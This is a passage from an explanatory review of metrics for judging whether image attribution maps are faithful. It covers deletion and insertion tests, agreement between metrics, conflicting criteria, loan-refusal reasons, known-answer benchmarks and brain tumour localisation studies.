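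The researchers applied this to a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with 1,000 images from each dataset. On COCO captions, removing the top 5% of pixels lowered the score to 71 with their own maps and to 76 with the next best method. Insertion was uninformative at that level because every method scored within 0.12 of zero. On a second dataset, OpenPSG, all seven methods scored between −2.7 and −11.8 with 5% of the pixels restored, so the original answer was less likely with a few scattered pixels than with no image at all. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, so it doesn't show how far the score would have fallen after removing a random 5% of the pixels.

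## Whether the tests agree with each other and with known answers

Researchers can check whether a masking metric is consistent, or test it against known answers. A consistent metric ranks attribution methods in much the same order across images and datasets, and in much the same order as related metrics do. To test a metric against known answers, researchers use cases where they already know the right attribution and see whether the metric gives it the best score. Consistency is easier to measure but proves less, since even a metric that ranked methods alphabetically would give the same order on every image and dataset.

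### Agreement across images and between metrics

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to check whether the tests agree with each other. They used reliability tests from psychometrics, the field that studies psychological tests. They found that a metric's scores depended heavily on the image, and that metrics with the same purpose often correlated poorly. The scores also changed greatly depending on whether pixels were masked with zeros or noise, and whether the most or least important pixels were masked first.

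*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* repeated the exercise on a larger scale, comparing 14 attribution methods on eight datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each. Two datasets had greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, three had colour images of 32 × 32, and three had photographs of 224 × 224. The metrics included deletion and insertion in both orders, a version of deletion that removes whole image segments, and the smallest number of pixels that changes the prediction. The deletion tests tracked the logit and stopped after masking 15% of the pixels, to limit the effect of unfamiliar inputs.

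To measure agreement across images, the researchers treated each image as a judge who ranks the 14 methods. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among the judges, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking, and 0.5 if the images disagree half as much as random rankings would. Most of the metrics had a low alpha. Agreement was best on the small greyscale images, and insertion did badly on nearly every dataset. No group of metrics was the most consistent on every dataset.

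Some of this disagreement comes from the metrics' own sampling. Sensitivity-n hides random sets of $n$ pixels and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the hidden pixels' scores. It uses only 100 sets, a tiny sample of the possible sets in a large photograph, so the researchers tried hiding random sets of segments instead. This version gave much steadier results on large photographs when they scored the same 256 images 100 times. A low alpha can therefore mean that the metric is noisy, or that the best attribution method differs from image to image.

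Different metrics correlated weakly with one another, but versions of the same metric with different masks correlated well. These are some of the rank correlations on ImageNet, where "mean" is the dataset's mean colour and "noise" is uniform noise:

| Test | Mean and blur | Mean and noise | Blur and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most important first | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Deletion, least important first | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
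| Insertion, most important first | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Segment deletion, most important first | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Fewest deletions that change the prediction | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The researchers conclude that the masks give largely redundant information, and advise choosing one sensible mask instead of running them all. This doesn't necessarily contradict Picard and colleagues' finding that the replacement changed the deletion ranking considerably, because the two studies measured different things. The correlations in the table were calculated across images for each attribution method separately, then averaged over the methods. They show that an image with a high score under one mask tends to have a high score under another, but they don't show whether the methods keep their order.

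Suppose method 1 has deletion areas of 12 and 6 on two images with the mean colour, and 15 and 8 with a blur. Method 2 has 13 and 7 with the mean colour, and 14 and 7.5 with the blur. For each method, the first image has the higher area under both masks, so the areas under the two masks correlate perfectly across the images. But method 1 scores better (lower) on both images with the mean colour, and method 2 scores better on both with the blur.

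I would be just as cautious about another recommendation in the paper.

The researchers found strong negative correlations between scores from the two removal orders and suggest running only one. But both orders start from the same intact image, so an image with a high logit tends to have a large area under the curve in both, whichever attribution is being tested. This shared starting point alone produces a negative correlation if one score is reversed so that higher is better. Blücher and colleagues found that one order can rank Integrated Gradients first while the other ranks it last.

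### Different datasets, different winners

DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's scores over several reference inputs, which makes it slower but gives it a firmer basis in the theory of Shapley values. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* counted how often DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on the same image. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP won on 60% to 80% of images under most metrics. On the small colour images of CIFAR-10, the two methods were much closer. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT won on a majority of images under almost every metric. The networks also differed between datasets, so the change may be due to the network as much as to the images.

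On the larger images, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did better on some metrics, while DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and expected gradients did better on others. This is probably because the first two produce coarse maps and the other three produce fine ones. On the greyscale images, most methods beat random scores on nearly every metric.

The researchers therefore recommend testing attribution methods on the data and network where people will use them. A tester starts with a small pilot, drops the metrics with low alphas, and keeps a few that correlate weakly with one another. In their example, the researchers used 64 ImageNet photographs for the pilot and dropped every metric with an alpha below 0.3. This saves effort but can select for a shared bias, because a metric that always gives smooth maps high scores would pass easily.

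### One formula for eight criteria

Shanklin and colleagues ask why the metrics conflict in the first place. Their answer starts from a formula that covers many of them:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation and $s$ is the model's score for the class it predicted. Each $\omega$ is one comparison between the original input and an altered one. The distribution $\nu$ determines which comparisons the tester makes, the rule $\ell$ rates the model's response to each, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the ratings into one number. They rewrite eight published criteria in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations:

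| Criterion | Altered inputs | Good result | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes | Output changes as the scores predict | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Larger drops for sets with larger total scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Top features deleted | Large drop | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top features replaced, in growing numbers | Large drop | Mean |
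| Prediction gap, important features | Top features disturbed | Large change in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the top features kept | Small drop | One comparison |
| Insertion area | Top features restored, in growing numbers | High output | Mean |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Other features disturbed | Small change | Mean |

The first two criteria test whether the scores predict the size of the model's response. The next three test whether the model depends on the top features, and the last three test whether those features are enough. Remove-and-retrain tests don't fit the formula because they change the model as well as the input.

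A small example shows how much the criteria can disagree. A model has four features, each on or off, and its output is 20 when all four are on. Switching off only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. With only two features on, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. With one feature or none on, the output is 0. Shanklin and colleagues compare three attributions on infidelity, and on sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the top two features. The insertion and deletion areas in the table are calculated from the same outputs.

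| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) | Insertion (high) | Deletion (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 7.50 | 6.00 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 9.00 | 8.00 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 | 8.25 | 7.25 |

Each attribution comes first on at least one criterion. Different attributions win on comprehensiveness and deletion area, even though both measure the effect of removing top features. Hiding features 3 and 4 together lowers the output by 19, the largest drop for any pair. Hiding feature 1 alone lowers it by 12 in a single step, which has a greater effect on the deletion area.

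### Three possible reasons for the conflict

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the conflict is best explained by people agreeing on what faithfulness means but filling in its details differently, rather than by disagreement about the meaning or by errors in measuring the same thing. All eight criteria check a claim about the model against the model's outputs, but an attribution doesn't come with a fixed claim. A list of top features can mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. In the example, both readings are precise, and they favour different lists. More accurate measurement wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the outputs are already exact.

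The argument is convincing for these eight criteria, but partly because of how Shanklin and colleagues chose them. Their formula admits only criteria based on the model's outputs, but Zhang and McMillan switch off internal channels to see whether the model classifies a masked image by the same route as the original. Someone who takes that as the standard of faithfulness disagrees about what the word means, which is the first of the three reasons. Measurement error also remains a problem in practice. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of the claim or part of the measurement.

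### Choosing a criterion for a loan refusal

If there is no single correct criterion, the tester has to justify one for the task at hand. Shanklin and colleagues suggest looking at the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Nair and colleagues (2022), at Wells Fargo, proposed a method for choosing the reasons in these notices. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. Shapley values then show what share of the gap between the two scores each factor accounts for. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

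The reference profile plays the same role as a replacement value in a masking test, and here three considerations favour a profile that only just qualifies. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and it should help applicants see where they fell short. The official commentary on the rules also gives an example that compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark. Nair and colleagues allow for such a profile, but their illustration uses one with favourable values, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

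The choice of comparison profile can change the first reason on the notice. In an invented linear model, the log-odds of default rise by 0.05 for each percentage point of available credit in use and by 0.3 for each missing year of credit history. An applicant uses 70% of the available credit and has 4 years of history. Compared with a profile that just qualifies, with 50% and 6 years, credit use adds 1.0 to the log-odds and history adds 0.6. Compared with a much stronger profile, with 40% and 16 years, credit use adds 1.5 and history adds 3.6. The notice would list credit use first under the first comparison and history first under the second.

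The setting is less helpful when features interact. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice that gives two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

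A comprehensiveness test would also count against that notice. Replacing late payments and inquiries lowers the log-odds by 5.5, while replacing late payments and credit history lowers them by 7. But ranking factors by their individual effects doesn't always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, then when both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither is assigned any effect. Shanklin and colleagues don't choose a best approach. They recommend that anyone reporting a faithfulness score also state which comparisons it uses, how it rates and combines them, and why those choices suit the purpose.

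### The same maps under nine metrics

Conflicts like these also appear on real networks with large samples. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* compares versions of Integrated Gradients that differ in one respect at a time. In one comparison, both versions start from the same noise image and end at the same photograph. One follows the curved path that an image generator takes between them, and the other follows a straight line. These are the averages for a transformer that identifies pet breeds, over about 1,480 photographs:

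| Metric | Curved path | Straight line | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.665 | 0.656 | Curved |
| Deletion (low is good) | 0.260 | 0.257 | Neither |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.126 | 0.115 | Curved |
| Monotonicity correlation | 0.252 | 0.219 | Curved |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.502 | 0.505 | Neither |
| Highest-scored pixel on the animal | 0.721 | 0.728 | Neither |
| Top 1,000 pixels on the animal | 0.674 | 0.682 | Straight |
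| Top pixels matching the animal's area | 0.564 | 0.569 | Straight |
| Similarity to another class's map (low is good) | 0.552 | 0.524 | Straight |

The curved path does better on three metrics, the straight line does better on three, and the other three show no significant difference, after correcting for 96 such tests. With so many photographs, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The gap in insertion is 0.009, about an eighth of the standard deviation of the differences between paired photographs. The last four metrics don't measure faithfulness, so one path can do better on them and the other on insertion without contradiction.

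The metrics conflict more sharply in a second comparison in the paper, which uses straight lines only and 1,020 photographs of flowers. Each photograph's reference input is normally the noise image that the generator links to it, but in one version the researchers shuffled these noise images among the photographs. Shuffling improved deletion from 0.140 to 0.131 and insertion from 0.431 to 0.445, but it worsened the faithfulness correlation from 0.113 to 0.098 and the faithfulness estimate from 0.434 to 0.374. All four metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, and all four differences were significant.

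The disagreement between the faithfulness correlation and insertion is less surprising given how the two tests work. The faithfulness correlation hides random sets containing 5% of the colour values, so most of the photograph stays intact, and its result depends on the sizes of the attribution scores. Insertion starts with everything hidden and uses only the order of the scores. An attribution can rank the top pixels correctly while getting the sizes of their scores wrong.

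### Benchmarks with a built-in answer

The second kind of check needs a case where the right attribution is known. Researchers can write the model by hand, as in the four-feature example, or design data in which only certain features predict the label and then train a network on it. Hooker and colleagues did the latter with their 16-feature data. Like Zheng and colleagues, they found that ordinary removal tests could reward a wrong attribution.

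Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects into photographs of unrelated scenes and trained networks to name either the object or the scene. Since they knew where each object was, they could check whether an attribution gave it more weight for networks trained to name objects than for those trained to name scenes. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* points out that such a benchmark is tied to its own dataset, so it can't test an attribution on another network and its data.

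An adversarial patch can also provide a known answer. It is a small pattern, computed for a particular network, that changes the prediction wherever it appears. Since the patch caused the new prediction, a good attribution should highlight it. The impact coverage metric compares the patch's pixels with an equal number of top-ranked pixels, and divides the number in both sets by the number in at least one. If the patch has 2,500 pixels and 1,500 of the top 2,500 lie inside it, the score is 1,500 / 3,500, or 0.43.

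On all three photograph datasets in the study, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did far better than the other methods on the known-answer metric. This metric also ranked the methods more consistently across images than any other metric did. But masking metrics can favour different methods. On ImageNet, two of them, segment deletion and the fewest deletions that change the prediction, gave DeepSHAP a clear lead over Grad-CAM.

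That isn't enough to show that the masking metrics are wrong. They were run on ordinary photographs, while impact coverage was run on photographs with a patch. The patch is also a compact block, which favors coarse attribution maps. If the network responded to only 500 of the patch's 2,500 pixels, an attribution could rank those 500 first and the next 2,000 from outside the patch. Its impact coverage would be 500 / 4,500, or 0.11, despite including every pixel that mattered.

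The same difficulty affects any benchmark that relies on designed data. The designer knows which features carry the label, but the network may use only some of them. Suppose every picture in one class has a red square and a blue square, and no other picture has either. The network can reach perfect accuracy using only the red square. An attribution that gives all the credit to the red square is then correct, but it gets a lower score from a benchmark whose answer key includes both squares. An overfitted network may even use features that carry no information about the label.

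Hiding the blue square would show whether the network uses it, but this is itself a masking test, so the altered picture may be unlike those the network was trained on. The designer can reduce this risk by including some pictures with only one square in the training set. A network that classifies all of those correctly must be able to use either square, so the intended answer is closer to what the network does. The benchmark still doesn't determine how much credit each square deserves when both are present. In the four-feature example, we know every output that the criteria use, and different attributions still score best on different criteria.

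### Overlap with a tumour

Medical images often come with an expert's outline of the disease, but the network may rely on other pixels, so the outline is not a known answer for what an attribution should highlight. The same problem can arise with photographs. In the ImageNet results of *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* for a ResNet50, guided backpropagation matched the objects' bounding boxes better than every other method on two of the three localisation metrics. But it did not explain the predictions, since its faithfulness correlation was −0.001 and its maps for the correct class and for a random other class had a similarity of 0.955.

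Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, examined the same problem in brain scans. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with three types of tumour. Radiologists had outlined the tumour in each slice. They trained one ResNet50 in the ordinary way and another with an extra penalty for Grad-CAM maps that don't move with the image, so flipping a scan should flip its map. The penalty doesn't use the tumour outlines. They repeated the training five times, each time holding out a different group of patients for testing.

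| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Highest-scored pixel inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of total score inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (high is good) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (low is good) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Segment removal (high is good) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Overlap with the tumour clearly improved, but only one of the three masking metrics did. Another got worse and the third stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation is not evidence of better faithfulness, and that studies should report the two separately.

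The masking results may be even weaker evidence about the maps than this suggests. Insertion and deletion both rose by 0.05, so the difference between them is 0.37 for both networks. We would expect this if the second network gave higher probabilities to masked scans, whichever pixels were missing. The changes are also smaller than the standard deviations across the five groups, which were 0.06 or 0.07. The two rows of maps come from different networks, so the scores depend on the networks as well as the explanations.

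The outline may also be the wrong reference for judging the maps, because earlier work on these scans showed that the type of tumour can be predicted from the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice, without looking at the tumour. Both networks identified pituitary tumours with over 94% accuracy, yet the highest-scored pixel fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of those scans. The maps may be poor, or the networks may be using the surroundings. If the networks are using them, a map that moved towards the tumour would look better to a radiologist but be less faithful. Hiding the tumour, and then an equal area of healthy tissue, would test more directly how much each network relies on the tumour.
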